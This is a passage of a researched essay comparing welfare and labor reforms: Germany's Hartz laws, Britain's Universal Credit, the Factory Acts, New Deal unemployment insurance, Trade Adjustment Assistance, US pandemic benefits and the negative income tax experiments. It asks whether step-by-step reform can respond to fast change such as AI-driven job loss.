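Germany had struggled with high unemployment since soon after unification in 1990. A scandal triggered reform in early 2002, when auditors found that the Federal Employment Agency had exaggerated how many people it placed in jobs. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder appointed a commission under Peter Hartz, the personnel director of Volkswagen. Its proposals became the core of Agenda 2010, a broader program Schröder announced in 2003, according to Centre for Public Impact's *The Hartz employment reforms in Germany*.

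Parliament enacted the reforms as four laws. Hartz I loosened the rules on temporary agency work and gave job seekers vouchers for training. Hartz II exempted employees earning up to €400 a month in "mini-jobs" from tax and social contributions, and it subsidized unemployed people who started businesses. Hartz III reorganized the Federal Employment Agency.

Hartz IV, which took effect in January 2005, was by far the most disputed of the Hartz reforms. Until then, people whose unemployment insurance ran out could draw a means-tested benefit worth a little over half their past net pay, with no time limit. Hartz IV merged this benefit with social assistance into a flat payment, initially €345 a month in western Germany, plus rent. A skilled worker who had earned well for twenty years could now fall to the same income as someone who had never worked.

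The plan's early results were bad enough that a chancellor judging it by its first six months would have abandoned it. Registered unemployment passed 5 million in January 2005, mainly because the new law counted people on social assistance who were able to work. Schröder lost an important state election in May, called an early national election and lost that too. German unemployment then fell from almost 11 percent in 2005 to 7.5 percent in 2008 and 5.5 percent at the end of 2012, according to Krebs and Scheffel (2013). In Spain, it rose by almost 17 percentage points between 2008 and 2012.

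Economists still dispute how much of the fall in unemployment the reforms caused. Hochmuth, Kohlbrecher and colleagues compare earlier simulations of Hartz IV, whose estimates range from 0.1 percentage points (Launov and Wälde) to 2.8 (Krause and Uhlig). Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about how much Hartz IV cut benefits for the long-term unemployed. The cut is hard to measure because Hartz IV sharply reduced the income of former high earners but left some low-paid parents no worse off. Hochmuth and colleagues avoided the problem by estimating the effect from employers' hiring behavior, and concluded that Hartz IV was a major cause of the fall. Launov and Wälde thought that reorganizing the employment agency had reduced unemployment considerably more than cutting benefits had.

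Most of these studies test whether the reform made unemployed people find work faster. IZA's *What hides behind the German labor market miracle* instead summarizes research on how often people lost or left their jobs. Fewer separations explained 76 percent of the fall in unemployment, and the largest reductions were among well-paid workers with long careers, for whom the old benefit had been worth most. The researchers calculate that unemployment would have been 50 percent higher without the reform. That would have put the 2012 rate at about 8 percent instead of 5.5, so the reform would account for roughly half of the decline.

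The main rival explanation, from Christian Dustmann and colleagues' *From Sick Man of Europe to Economic Superstar* (2014), is that Germany recovered because wage bargaining moved from whole industries to single firms. This shift required no new law, because German unions and employers set wages by contract with little interference from the state. From the mid-1990s, when employers could credibly threaten to move production to Eastern Europe, unions increasingly let individual firms depart from the industry agreement in return for keeping jobs. Labor costs began to fall relative to those of Germany's competitors years before the Hartz commission existed. Bofinger's *Hartz IV* (2017) offers a simpler explanation, that the economic cycle turned up and the damage from unification wore off.

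The timing supports Dustmann and colleagues' account of competitiveness but fits their account of jobs less well, because unemployment was still rising in 2005 after a decade of decentralized bargaining. In *No Role for the Hartz Reforms?*, Burda and Seele examined wages and employment together, because greater demand for workers should have raised both. They found that demand for labor was fairly stable and that more people were offering to work after 2003. This counts against Bofinger's upswing explanation, but less against Dustmann's, because unions that accept lower pay produce a similar pattern.

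The two leading explanations may also depend on each other. An experienced worker who would get a flat €345 a month after about a year without a job has a strong reason to accept a pay freeze that keeps the factory open. If workers accepted pay freezes for this reason, the reform worked partly through the bargaining system, and a country that copied Hartz IV without German bargaining might get much less from it. The evidence can't settle this because Germany changed four laws in two years while bargaining was also changing, which is the confusion of causes that Popper warned about.

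Hartz IV covered everyone at once, but researchers could evaluate the smaller parts of the plan better by comparing participants with similar people who had not taken part. *Before and After the Hartz Reforms* (2007), by Lena Jacobi and Jochen Kluve, summarizes a large independent study of the first three laws that parliament had requested. The study found that training and start-up subsidies helped people into work, while the state-backed temporary employment agencies, one of the commission's favorite ideas, kept people unemployed for longer. The government soon dropped the requirement to run these agencies.

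Germany's main difficulty was the design of the Hartz reforms, not their delivery. The reforms were meant to make long unemployment less comfortable, and the losses this caused led to the political reaction. PRI's *Did landmark labor reforms pave Germany's success?* (2016) reports that critics still blamed the reforms for an explosion of low-paid work. But the low-wage sector had begun to grow in the 1990s, before the reforms, so they can't be the only cause.

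Later governments and the Constitutional Court corrected the plan piece by piece. In 2008 the government extended unemployment insurance for older workers to as much as two years, and in 2015 it introduced a national minimum wage. The court ruled in 2010 that officials had not calculated the flat payment properly, and in 2019 it limited most penalties for refusing work to 30 percent of the payment. In 2023 a coalition led by Schröder's own party replaced Hartz IV with a more generous "citizen's benefit". The next coalition agreed in 2025 to replace that with a stricter version, planned for July 2026. None of these changes restored the old benefit tied to past pay.

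If Dustmann and colleagues are right, much of the German recovery came from small steps, through thousands of separate workplace deals. The government could also have introduced Hartz IV more gradually, by keeping the old benefit for existing recipients and applying the new one to later claims. That would have spared many of the people who felt most betrayed and given researchers two groups to compare.

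### Why Universal Credit collapsed

By the mid-2000s Britain had so many benefits that officials could not agree on the number. The National Audit Office, which checks government spending for Parliament, put it at "around 40". Roy Sainsbury, one of the first advocates of a single benefit, told Timmins that fifty years of incremental change had produced "something of a monster".

The worst problems came from how the benefits combined. In 2010 a low-paid parent who earned another £1 could pay 31p in income tax and national insurance and lose 39p in tax credits, the main in-work benefit. Housing and council tax benefits then fell by 85 percent of the remaining 30p, so the family kept 4.5p.

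A small step would hardly have helped. If the government had cut the loss of tax credits from 39p to 29p for each extra pound earned, the family would have had 40p left before the other two benefits fell, and 6p afterwards. The government would have taken back 8.5p of the 10p it gave up in tax credits through those other benefits. Cuts to the separate withdrawal rates were therefore complementary reforms, since cutting the tax credit rate would have helped the family more if the other rates had been cut too.

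Universal Credit replaced overlapping benefit withdrawal rates with a single rate. The November 2010 plan merged unemployment, sickness, housing and low-income benefits and two tax credits into one monthly payment, which would fall by 65p for each extra pound of after-tax pay. The reduction is now 55p. Universal Credit left out council tax support, which the government handed to local authorities, partly to save £500 million. Ministers in the Department for Work and Pensions, which ran the project, thought the handover was "barmy".

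Under the plan, all 8 million households would move to Universal Credit by October 2017. David Freud, later one of the ministers responsible, had estimated in 2007 that a new system would take at least eight years just to introduce. The National Audit Office's 2013 audit, *Universal Credit early progress*, found that the department could not explain how it had chosen its timetable. Stephen Brien, who helped design the benefit, told Timmins that the reason was political, because the system had to be running before the next election "to make it irreversible". Rushing to make the system harder to reverse also made the designers' mistakes harder to correct.

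Programmers started work on Universal Credit before officials had settled its rules. The department was also cutting its running costs by 26 percent, managing 11 other major projects and using a method of software development that was new to it. Five civil servants led the project in succession in a little over three years. When outside reviewers visited the developers in January 2013, some staff burst into tears with relief at being able to tell someone what was happening. The government stopped the project the next month and restarted it with a new team. In September, on the day the auditors made the restart public, the minister Iain Duncan Smith told Parliament that the benefit would arrive "on time and on budget". Even in a democracy, a department that rewarded good news had kept its failures hidden for a while, as Popper feared planners would.

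By early 2014 fewer than 5,000 people were receiving Universal Credit, when the plan called for almost a million.

### How small steps rescued a large plan

The second attempt kept the design but changed the method. In November 2014 the department opened a new online system to 24 claimants in one part of south London, with more than 100 people watching for problems. The department then added couples, then families, and from May 2016 extended the system to other areas five offices at a time. It took three years to reach the first quarter of job centers and nine months to reach the rest.

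This caution was expensive because the department also kept the original software running for simple cases so that staff could learn from them. The National Audit Office's *Rolling out Universal Credit* (2018) puts the cost of that interim service at £837 million and reports that most of its systems would not be reused. The completion date slipped to 2022, then 2023, then 2024. Parliament and the Treasury caused some of these delays, because each new rule, such as a limit on support for third children, meant rewriting software. The pandemic also halted development.

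Meanwhile, claimants suffered from both the design of Universal Credit and its delivery. Each payment was based on the previous month's earnings and took a further week to process, so new claimants waited five weeks for money, whereas unemployed people had usually waited about two under the old system. The Treasury added a sixth week purely to save money, and removed it only after a revolt in Parliament. In 2017 the department also paid about 113,000 new claims late, a quarter of the total, by an average of four weeks. Landlords reported more rent arrears, and food banks in some areas reported more visitors. The department denied that Universal Credit caused hardship, arguing that claimants could take a loan. In its own survey, four in ten claimants were in financial difficulty, although Timmins points out that the survey didn't compare them with people on the old benefits, many of whom were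 also struggling.

### What Universal Credit achieved

Universal Credit did fix the problem that small steps could not. Timmins cites Institute for Fiscal Studies calculations that the share of workers who lose at least 70p of each extra pound they earn has fallen from 26 to 9 percent. The benefit also costs less to run, saving £349 million in 2022–23 compared with the old system. Fraud and error were supposed to fall, but there is little sign that they have. Nearly half of households gain from the change and nearly a third lose, and more than a fifth are at least £2,000 a year worse off.

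The effect on employment is small and uncertain. An early study found that claimants were 4 percentage points more likely to find work within six months than similar people on the old unemployment benefit. Later work put the figure at 2 points for single people without children and 5 for lone parents. The newest of these studies covers people who claimed in 2018, the last year in which some areas still ran the old system and could be used for comparison. Once a reform replaces the old system everywhere, researchers can no longer observe what would have happened without it. The government first forecast that 300,000 more people would be in work, then lowered the figure to 200,000. The National Audit Office concluded that nobody would ever be able to check whether this had happened.

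Moving people from the old benefits to Universal Credit went more smoothly than expected, partly because the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) met charities and landlords every month to catch problems early. But everyone had to make a new claim. *Completing the move to Universal Credit* (DWP, 2026) reports that of 2.35 million people who received a notice, 360,030 did not claim and lost their old benefit. Some had too much in savings or only a small award to lose, but neither officials nor charities can fully explain why so many did not claim. About 815,000 households received a top-up to protect their previous income. In October 2026 a minister told Parliament that the government had not assessed how many of those who moved were worse off in real terms (UK Parliament, *Universal Credit*, 2026).

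By March 2026 Universal Credit had 8.4 million claimants, half of whom had no obligation to look for work, according to Resolution Foundation's *8.4 million people now claim Universal Credit* (2026). Two of the last old benefits closed at the end of that month. UK Parliament's *Abolition of Legacy Benefits* (2026) gives June 30 as the closing date for the remaining two, with extra time for people who needed someone to manage their claim. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) reports that in November the government said it would publish a plan for further welfare reform and introduce legislation in 2027.

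Delivery and politics caused most of Universal Credit's failures, and a slower start would have avoided many of them. The project depended on a new tax system that reported people's earnings every month. The government could have first used those reports to correct tax credits, whose annual assessments had left claimants with billions of pounds of debt. It could then have merged the benefits, perhaps two at a time. It would have reached the lower withdrawal rates later than the original plan promised, but quite possibly before 2026.

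The pandemic provided the strongest argument for having built a single system. When Britain locked down in March 2020, almost a million people claimed Universal Credit within two weeks. The website stayed up, and the government paid about 93 percent of claims on time, though it relaxed its checks and fraud rose. It announced an extra £20 a week on March 20 and was paying it by April 6. The same increase would have taken many months under the old benefits because their computers were so outdated. If AI suddenly displaced many workers, a welfare system would face similar demands. Universal Credit could handle the claims in 2020 because it had reached every job center before the pandemic. Six years earlier, the old benefits would have had to take almost all of them.

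## How did step-by-step reform cope with fast economic change?

When the pandemic began, Britain had a benefit it had recently rebuilt according to a plan, while the United States had unemployment insurance that Congress and the states had altered piece by piece since its creation in 1935. The table covers the American system in 1935 and in 2020, the British laws that limited working hours during the Industrial Revolution, and the American program for workers who lost their jobs to imports.

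| | Factory Acts | New Deal social insurance | Trade Adjustment Assistance and Chinese imports | Pandemic unemployment benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Problem recognized** | 1784 | First state bill in 1916; wide interest from 1931 | Imports surged after 2001; best-known study in 2013 | March 2020 |
| **Law** | 1802 | Wisconsin, 1932; national, August 1935 | Program created in 1962; no new one for Chinese imports | March 27, 2020 |
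| **Full operation** | 1853, after Parliament closed the main loopholes | 1939, when every state was paying unemployment benefits | Never reached most displaced workers | About June 2020 |
| **First large correction** | Paid inspectors, 1833 | Pensions for wives and survivors, 1939 | Wage insurance, 2002; service workers, 2009 | Tighter checks on claimants, December 2020 |

The first law took almost two decades to pass in the two oldest cases and about two weeks in 2020. How soon a law helped anyone depended largely on whether officials already had the means to enforce it or pay out the money.

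### The Factory Acts

In 1784 magistrates in Manchester resolved to stop apprenticing pauper children to cotton mills where they would work at night or for more than ten hours a day. Hutchins and Harrison, in *A History of Factory Legislation* (1903), call this the first public proposal for a ten-hour day. Twelve years later a board of health in the town, led by local doctors, found that mill children caught and spread fevers easily, and asked for a general law on factories.

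In 1802, Parliament passed a law that limited apprentices to twelve hours' work a day, phased out their night work and made local magistrates responsible for inspecting mills. Many of these apprentices were pauper children whom parishes had sent to mills in remote valleys, where water power was cheap and labor was scarce. Steam engines then let owners build mills in towns, where they could hire children who lived with their parents. The limit on hours did not apply to those children, so it covered a shrinking share of the young workforce even though its wording stayed the same.

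Enforcement also weakened. According to Innes's *Origins of the Factory Acts*, by 1819 few of the magistrates' visitors sent in reports, and more and more owners had stopped registering their mills. That year Parliament banned cotton mills from employing children under nine and extended the twelve-hour limit to everyone under 16. It still relied on magistrates to enforce the law, and only two prosecutions followed in six years.

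Innes thinks the 1802 law was important anyway, because later campaigners could argue that Parliament had already accepted the principle of regulating factories. Lancashire mill workers reasoned similarly in 1832. They said they would rather have a ten-hour law that didn't work than an eleven-hour law that did, because Parliament would eventually feel bound to enforce ten hours. They were roughly right, but it took Parliament another two decades.

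In 1833 Parliament limited children aged 9 to 12 to eight hours of work a day in most textile mills, and those aged 13 to 17 to twelve. It appointed four paid inspectors to enforce the limits, too few to police 4,000 mills, and UK Parliament's *The 1833 Factory Act* describes evasion as widespread. But the inspectors also had to send the government regular reports on how the law was working, and these may have been more useful than the prosecutions.

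The inspectors first found that they couldn't tell how old a child was. England did not require parents to register births until 1837, so the law relied on a doctor's certificate that a child looked at least nine. Hutchins and Harrison report that dentists and cow-doctors signed certificates, and that one Glasgow boy obtained them from a series of doctors and sold them for a shilling or two. The inspector for Manchester responded by accepting certificates only from surgeons he had chosen. The Home Secretary at first refused to allow this, then gave way, and the other inspectors copied it.

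Hours were harder to check. Leonard Horner, another inspector, told a parliamentary committee in 1840 that he could tell from lit windows when a mill was running too late at night, but could not tell from outside how long a particular child had worked. He believed that about nine tenths of mills kept to the twelve-hour limit, while the eight-hour limit for younger children was almost impossible to enforce. Some owners sent young workers out and called them back at different times, so that an inspector could never count them all together and might be told that a missing child was at dinner.

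Horner recommended counting every young worker's day from when the first of them started in the morning. He also wanted children to work only before or only after the midday meal, which would leave half the day for school. Parliament adopted both ideas in 1844. This is close to what Popper wanted from piecemeal reform, although the correction took eleven years to become law.

Each step also created support for the next. Owners who obeyed the law were losing business to those who didn't, and they petitioned Parliament to enforce it on everyone. A slump also helped the Ten Hours Act of 1847, which covered women and people under 18, to pass. Many mills had too few orders to run for even ten hours a day, which weakened opponents' longstanding argument that the country couldn't afford to lose the last two hours of work.

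When the Ten Hours Act passed in 1847, someone who had started in a cotton mill at nine in 1784 would have been 72. Owners went back to staggering hours, and in 1850 a court ruled that the wording of the law allowed it. Parliament then fixed the times of day at which women and young people could work, and did the same for children in 1853. According to UK Parliament's *Later factory legislation*, the rules did not cover factories in general until 1867.

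### How long did wages lag?

Those decades are also the usual historical example used to warn about AI, because wages appear to have stagnated while machines made the country richer. Allen (2009) calculates in *Engels' pause* that British output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by 12 percent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent.

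Allen explains both periods with a single model. New machines made capital more valuable, so profits rose, and owners invested part of those profits. Once they had built up enough capital to make full use of the new technology, wages rose along with output. If this is right, the recovery in pay came from investment rather than from the Factory Acts, though the Acts did shorten hours and make mills safer.

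The gap between growth in output per worker and growth in wages was probably smaller than Allen thought. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) uses newer data and puts the rise in output per worker between 1780 and 1840 at 38 percent. It also points out that Allen's own price index implies an 18 percent rise in wages. By 1850 wages had nearly caught up with output per worker.

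Crafts also finds that labor's share of national income hardly changed, even though wages lagged behind output. This was possible because workers made one set of goods and bought another. Suppose a cotton mill pays half its revenue in wages. New machines double the cloth each worker makes, and the price of cloth halves. Revenue and money wages stay the same, so labor's share is still half. But if the price of bread hasn't changed, workers can buy no more of it than before, despite producing twice as much cloth. If AI made software cheap today while rents kept rising, a government that tracked only labor's share would miss a similar squeeze on workers.

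Profits rose from 17 percent of national income in 1770 to 31 percent in 1860, but mostly at the expense of landlords. Crafts concludes that economists who want an example of rapid technical progress badly damaging labor's share "must look elsewhere".

His most important finding for the speed of reform is that the Industrial Revolution was slow. Output per worker grew by less than 0.4 percent a year before 1830. Total factor productivity, which measures how efficiently an economy uses labor, capital and land together, grew by 0.6 to 0.8 percent a year between 1830 and 1860. Dynan and colleagues start from an official American forecast of 1.1 percent a year for most private business, and their AI scenarios add half a percentage point or a full point. Parliament took half a century to pass an enforceable factory law, while Britain's economy was changing more slowly than America's would in even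 the mildest of those scenarios.

### Was the New Deal a blueprint or an experiment?

Alexander argues for tackling connected problems together and uses the New Deal as an example. But supporters of small steps can point to the state law that came before the New Deal and the decades of additions that followed it.

For years, American states tried separately to create unemployment insurance. Witte, in *An Historical Account of Unemployment Insurance in the Social Security Act*, traces the first bill to Massachusetts in 1916. A Wisconsin bill came within one vote of passing in 1921, and its supporters brought it back in every session for ten years. Wisconsin passed a law in February 1932. In 1933 legislators introduced 65 bills in 24 states, but at the end of 1934 Wisconsin was still the only state with a law. Witte, who directed the staff that prepared the national plan, thought the main obstacle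 everywhere was each state's fear that the cost would put its employers at a disadvantage against employers in other states.

This problem needed a change that applied to every state at once. More experiments could not solve it, because a lack of evidence was not the obstacle. A bill in Congress in February 1934 proposed such a change. The federal government would tax payrolls everywhere and let employers subtract what they paid into a state unemployment fund. Under the version that became law, the tax eventually reached 3 percent, and employers could subtract up to 90 percent of it. An employer with a $100,000 payroll owed $3,000, of which payments to a state fund could cover up to $2,700. If the state had no unemployment insurance, the whole $3,000 went to the federal government. A state therefore saved its employers nothing by refusing to act, and every state had an unemployment insurance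 law within two years.

Franklin Roosevelt announced that he would seek a broader program on June 8, 1934, and signed the Social Security Act on August 14, 1935, according to the chronology in *Social Security 1935-1941*. The committee that designed it had about five months and spent roughly $125,000. Its staff mostly summarized existing research and foreign experience. Most of the specialists first wanted a single federal system of unemployment insurance but couldn't agree on the details. They decided that a country with no experience of such insurance should allow states "wide latitude for experimentation".

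Wisconsin had supplied much of the expertise, but Congress copied its program before seeing the results. Wisconsin's employers began paying contributions only in July 1934, and the first unemployed worker received a check in August 1936, a year after the national law passed.

The Act was therefore a blueprint for old-age pensions, which Washington ran under one set of rules, and a framework for state experiments in unemployment insurance. The framework was extremely effective at getting every state to act, but less effective at helping states learn from one another. States did not have to adopt what had worked elsewhere, and they still differed widely eighty years later.

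Moving quickly also meant leaving many workers out. About half of American workers were outside the new pension system, according to *The Decision to Exclude Agricultural and Domestic Workers* (2010). They included farm workers and household servants, many of whom were Black. Charles Hamilton Houston, a civil rights lawyer, called the law a sieve with holes "just big enough for the majority of Negroes to fall through", as quoted in SAMHSA's *Charles H Houston and the New Deal Exclusion*.

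Historians disagree about the motive for the exclusions. According to *Left Out*, the most common explanation is that Southerners who dominated Congress designed them to keep Black workers out. It argues instead that the drafters of unemployment insurance were following foreign systems, which usually excluded the same occupations. *The Decision to Exclude Agricultural and Domestic Workers* also rejects the racial explanation for pensions. Collecting contributions from millions of households would have been hard, and Witte told Congress in 1935 that covering servants would probably require a system of stamps, according to the Social Security Administration's *Statements Giving Reasons Why Certain Groups Were Excluded From Social Security Act*. But this difficulty doesn't explain why the gap lasted so long. Congress brought many of these workers into the pension system in 1950 and more in 1954,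 and unemployment insurance did not cover a large share of farm workers until 1978.

Congress also added pensions for wives, widows and children in 1939, disability insurance in 1956 and health insurance for the elderly in 1965. Small steps worked well for groups that already belonged to the system or that its members cared about. They were slow to help outsiders with little political power, which is the weakness in Lindblom's reliance on watchdogs. Unemployment insurance still did not cover the self-employed when the pandemic began.

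### Trade Adjustment Assistance and the China shock

When Chinese imports surged after 2001, the United States already had a program for workers who lost their jobs to trade. Unlike mill workers in 1784, these workers did not have to wait for lawmakers to accept that government should help them.

In *The China Syndrome* (2013), the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson measured American job losses from Chinese competition by comparing 722 local labor markets by how much each depended on industries that China was entering. To separate China's growing strength from changes in American demand, they used the growth of Chinese exports to other rich countries. They attributed about a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese competition. A later paper by the three economists and two colleagues estimated that this competition eliminated 2.0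 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011, including jobs at suppliers and local shops.

Trade's effect on total national employment is less certain than the local damage, because comparing places doesn't show how many jobs trade created elsewhere. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that growth in services offset much of the loss, mainly in areas with more educated workers. That growth did little for furniture workers in North Carolina. Autor, Dorn and Hanson found in 2021 that employment in the hardest-hit places still had not recovered, about a decade after the surge in imports ended.

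Trade Adjustment Assistance provided very little of the help. In the places most exposed to Chinese imports, Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that spending on disability insurance rose over thirty times as much as spending on the trade program. Disability insurance is for people who can't work, and few who join it ever work again. It had become the main support for some displaced workers, though no one had planned this.

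The application process limited how many workers received aid. Workers, or someone acting for them, had to petition the Labor Department, which investigated whether trade had contributed to the layoffs. If it found that trade had, each worker then applied to a state agency and usually had to enroll in training to receive extended payments. Many people never heard of the program or couldn't show why their employer had let them go.

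The program worked reasonably well for those who got in. Some of the department's investigators were more lenient than others, so similar workers were accepted or rejected partly by luck. Benjamin Hyman used this to compare them and found that those accepted earned about $50,000 more in total over ten years. Their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end of that time. Dynan and colleagues report that Hyman suggested this was because technology kept changing which skills employers wanted. If so, training may lose its value sooner when AI changes those skills faster.

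The program is an example of policy drift, in which a rule's effects change because conditions change and the rule does not. The political scientist Jacob Hacker made the idea well known in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004). Congress had written the program for people who made "articles", when trade was mostly in goods. As firms began moving office work abroad, the same wording covered a smaller share of the workers who lost jobs to trade. In the early 2000s the Labor Department turned away laid-off programmers because it held that software was not an article. Congress did not open the program to service workers until 2009. The 1802 factory law had drifted in the same way when steam power moved mills into towns.

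Hacker's main point was that drift is often political. Voters notice when a legislature cuts a program, but not when it declines to update one. Opponents who could never win a vote to abolish a program can therefore get some of the same result by blocking updates, which is easy in a system with many vetoes. Drift is also a large part of why the gap between institutions and conditions grows from one reform to the next.

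The program's lapse in 2022 also resulted from inaction. Congress had usually renewed it as part of bargains over new trade agreements, and there was no such bargain that year.

Gimbel writes in The Argument that the country doesn't need "Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders", because nobody knows which workers AI will displace. The program's record supports her. Dynan and colleagues add that proving AI caused a layoff could be even harder than proving trade did. They suggest a new wage insurance program might cover anyone who loses a job in a mass layoff or a declining occupation, whatever the cause.

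### Pandemic unemployment benefits

Unemployment insurance, which Gimbel would build on, had drifted too. Employers pay the federal tax that supports it on only the first $7,000 of each worker's annual wages. Congress last raised that limit in 1983, when it was 46 percent of the average wage. It is now about 10 percent. States can tax more of each worker's wages, but many tax little more, and dozens ran out of money for benefits after the 2008 financial crisis. Several then cut benefits. By 2020, Florida and North Carolina paid benefits for at most 12 weeks, and only about 28 percent of unemployed Americans were receiving regular benefits.

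On March 27, 2020, two weeks after the president declared a national emergency, Congress expanded unemployment insurance. It added $600 a week to every payment, provided 13 extra weeks of benefits, and created a temporary program for the self-employed and others who didn't qualify for regular benefits.

Money arrived sooner when more of the system for paying it already existed. The Labor Department's inspector general found that states took an average of 25 days to begin paying the $600, which went to people already in their files. This was not much slower than Universal Credit, which took 17 days to deliver a smaller increase. States took an average of 38 days to begin paying the self-employed, whose earnings they had never recorded. The extra weeks of benefits took 50 days to begin, although fewer people needed them immediately.

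Individual claimants often waited longer. More than 3 million people filed claims in the week before the law passed, compared with a previous record of about 700,000. Before the pandemic, states made almost all first payments within three weeks, but by June they did so for only a little over half.

Some lawmakers wanted to replace a fixed percentage of each person's lost pay, but many states could not have programmed their old computers to do that quickly. Congress chose $600 a week because that amount plus the average state benefit roughly matched the average wage. Someone who had earned $500 a week might get $250 from the state and $850 in total, or 170 percent of her old pay. Someone who had earned $1,500 might get a state maximum of $500 and $1,100 in total, or 73 percent. Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra calculated that about three quarters of eligible workers could receive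 more than they had lost.

Despite this, the payments raised spending much more than they discouraged work. Ganong, Noel, Vavra and colleagues studied JPMorgan Chase customers' bank accounts and found that in the spring of 2020, people with jobs cut their spending by about 10 percent, while people on unemployment benefits raised theirs by about 10 percent. Those still waiting for their benefits cut spending by about 20 percent, so the delays did measurable harm. The researchers found that the extra money slowed the return to work only slightly.

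In the summer of 2021, governors in about half the states ended some or all of the federal benefits early, which allowed another test. Kyle Coombs, Arindrajit Dube and colleagues followed people who had been receiving the benefits. In those states, the share still on benefits fell by 35 percentage points relative to other states, but the share in work rose by only 4.4 points, so about one in eight of the people who lost benefits had found a job because of the cutoff. A permanent benefit of this size might discourage work more than these two studies suggest, because few employers were hiring in 2020 and people expected the money to stop soon.

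Fraud was the largest cost of acting quickly. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, estimated that fraud took $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11 to 15 percent of everything paid. The new program for the self-employed was especially vulnerable because applicants could at first state their past earnings without proof. The Labor Department later estimated that about 36 percent of that program's payments were improper, including honest mistakes. Congress required proof of past work and identity checks in December 2020, nine months after the program began.

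If Congress had covered the self-employed in an ordinary year, states could have collected these workers' earnings records and tested identity checks before millions of people applied. But federal funding for administration discouraged such preparation because it depends partly on the number of claims. States therefore had the least money for better computers when unemployment was low and officials had time to install them.

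The $600 weekly supplement ended in July 2020 because Congress had tied it to a date rather than to the state of the labor market. The last federal additions expired in September 2021, and the self-employed lost their coverage again. Congress provided $2 billion in 2021 to repair the state systems, but took back half of it in 2023. Gimbel observes that people stopped reading about months-long waits for benefits because fewer people needed benefits, not because governments had fixed the system.

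## Can policy trials give answers in time?

Congress chose the $600 supplement within two weeks and learned how it affected work only afterward. In a trial, a government first gives a policy to some people and compares them with similar people who don't get it, then decides whether to extend it to everyone. In Dewatripont and Roland's model of staged reform, a trial would be a first stage that is very easy to undo.

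A trial result is useful for trial-and-error reform only if it arrives before the decision. It must also be reliable, meaning that the policy caused the difference between the groups, rather than chance or who dropped out. And it must be valid for the conditions in which the policy will run, which may differ from those of the trial.

A trial's reliability depends heavily on how many people take part. Suppose half the people in a trial have jobs. With 150 people in each group, chance alone can easily produce a gap of 11 percentage points between the groups' employment rates. With 1,000 people receiving the policy and 2,000 in the comparison group, the gap that chance can easily produce falls to about 4 points.

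### The negative income tax experiments

In 1965 the Office of Economic Opportunity, which led President Johnson's antipoverty program, proposed a national negative income tax. The office failed to persuade the president and turned to an experiment instead, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Materials Related to Welfare Research and Experimentation* (1978).

A negative income tax pays families with low incomes and takes back part of the payment as they earn more. Moffitt (1981), in *The negative income tax*, gives the formula

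*B* = *G* − *tY*

where *B* is the payment, *G* is the amount guaranteed to a family with no other income, *Y* is the family's income, and *t* is the share of each extra dollar that the government takes back. On average, the experiments set *G* near the poverty line, which was $6,191 for a family of four in 1977, and *t* at 50 percent. A family that earned $4,000 would get $4,191, and payments would stop at an income of $12,382.

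Researchers ran four of these experiments. They began in New Jersey and Pennsylvania in 1968, in rural North Carolina and Iowa in 1970, in Seattle and Denver in 1970, and in Gary, Indiana, in 1971. About 8,700 families took part, most of them for three years. Husbands who received the payments worked 1 to 8 percent fewer hours than those who didn't, and women heading families alone worked 12 to 28 percent fewer. Estimates of the reduction for wives ranged from almost nothing to 55 percent, though Moffitt suspected that the highest figure was a fluke. Most men did not reduce their hours, and those who did mainly spent longer between jobs.

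Some of these figures were wrong. Moffitt reports that women in Gary who received payments had underreported their earnings, and that the true reduction in their work was probably about 9 percent rather than 28. Riddell and Riddell (2025), in *What Did We Learn from the North American Income Maintenance Experiments?*, found that the original analysts in New Jersey had left out about half of the families, including those whose marriages ended. With the missing families included, the share of women in work fell by 17 to 26 percent there and in a similar Canadian trial in Manitoba, where earlier researchers had found little effect. Random assignment also appears to have failed in Gary and Seattle. Researchers were still revising the results more than half a century after Congress wanted an answer, around 1970.

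### What Congress knew when it voted

President Nixon proposed the Family Assistance Plan in August 1969. It was a negative income tax for families with children, combined with a work requirement, and a later version guaranteed $2,400 a year to a family of four, according to Time's *The Nixon and Mills Bill*.

The House passed the Family Assistance Plan by 243 votes to 155 on April 16, 1970 (Voteview, *Key Vote 91st Congress*). The only experimental evidence then was a brief report on the first year of the New Jersey trial, and the Seattle trial had not yet enrolled anyone. The House passed a revised plan by 288 to 132 in June 1971 (Ball, 1973, *Social Security Amendments of 1972*). By then researchers had 18 months of data on half of the New Jersey sample and had found no significant fall in family earnings. The final New Jersey results were not due until June 1973.

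The two sides disagreed about whether reform should wait for the results. In a paper included in the Senate Finance Committee's *Income Maintenance Experiments* (1972), welfare officials wrote that the experiments were "not necessary to justify the basic welfare reform" and would guide later changes to it. In the foreword, the committee's chairman, Russell Long, noted that no results were available yet and stressed the need for careful experiments before Congress adopted any guaranteed income. Skeptics thus had a respectable reason to wait while the trials were unfinished.

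Better evidence might not have saved the plan. Michelmore writes that both liberals and conservatives reviled it, and that the Senate Finance Committee rejected it twice. The law Nixon signed in October 1972 created a guaranteed income for elderly, blind and disabled people but left out the family plan.

The experiments did answer some practical questions in time. In a sample of 100 Seattle families, 19 would have qualified for payments if officials counted income over a year. Another 23 would have qualified if officials counted it monthly, because poor families' earnings varied so much. The House committee used such findings to choose a rule for its bill. Researchers could answer this question before the trial ended because they needed records of people's incomes rather than years of observing how people responded to the payments.

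### A timely answer that was probably wrong

The finding that influenced Congress most was about marriage. In 1977 researchers reported that breakups had almost doubled among couples in the Seattle-Denver experiment. The Carter administration was then arguing that its proposal of cash and jobs for poor two-parent families would keep families together. *Do income maintenance programs break up marriages?* (Cain and Wissoker, 1988) describes how Long and fellow senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan used the results to challenge the administration at hearings in 1978.

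Many of the couples had been offered subsidized job training as well as payments. Cain and Wissoker separated the two and used data from every year of the experiment. They found 14 percent more breakups among couples offered only the payments, a difference that could be due to chance. After they adjusted for biases in the design, the difference fell to less than 5 percent. Riddell and Riddell found that the original result came entirely from Seattle, and they saw no effect on divorce in Denver or Manitoba.

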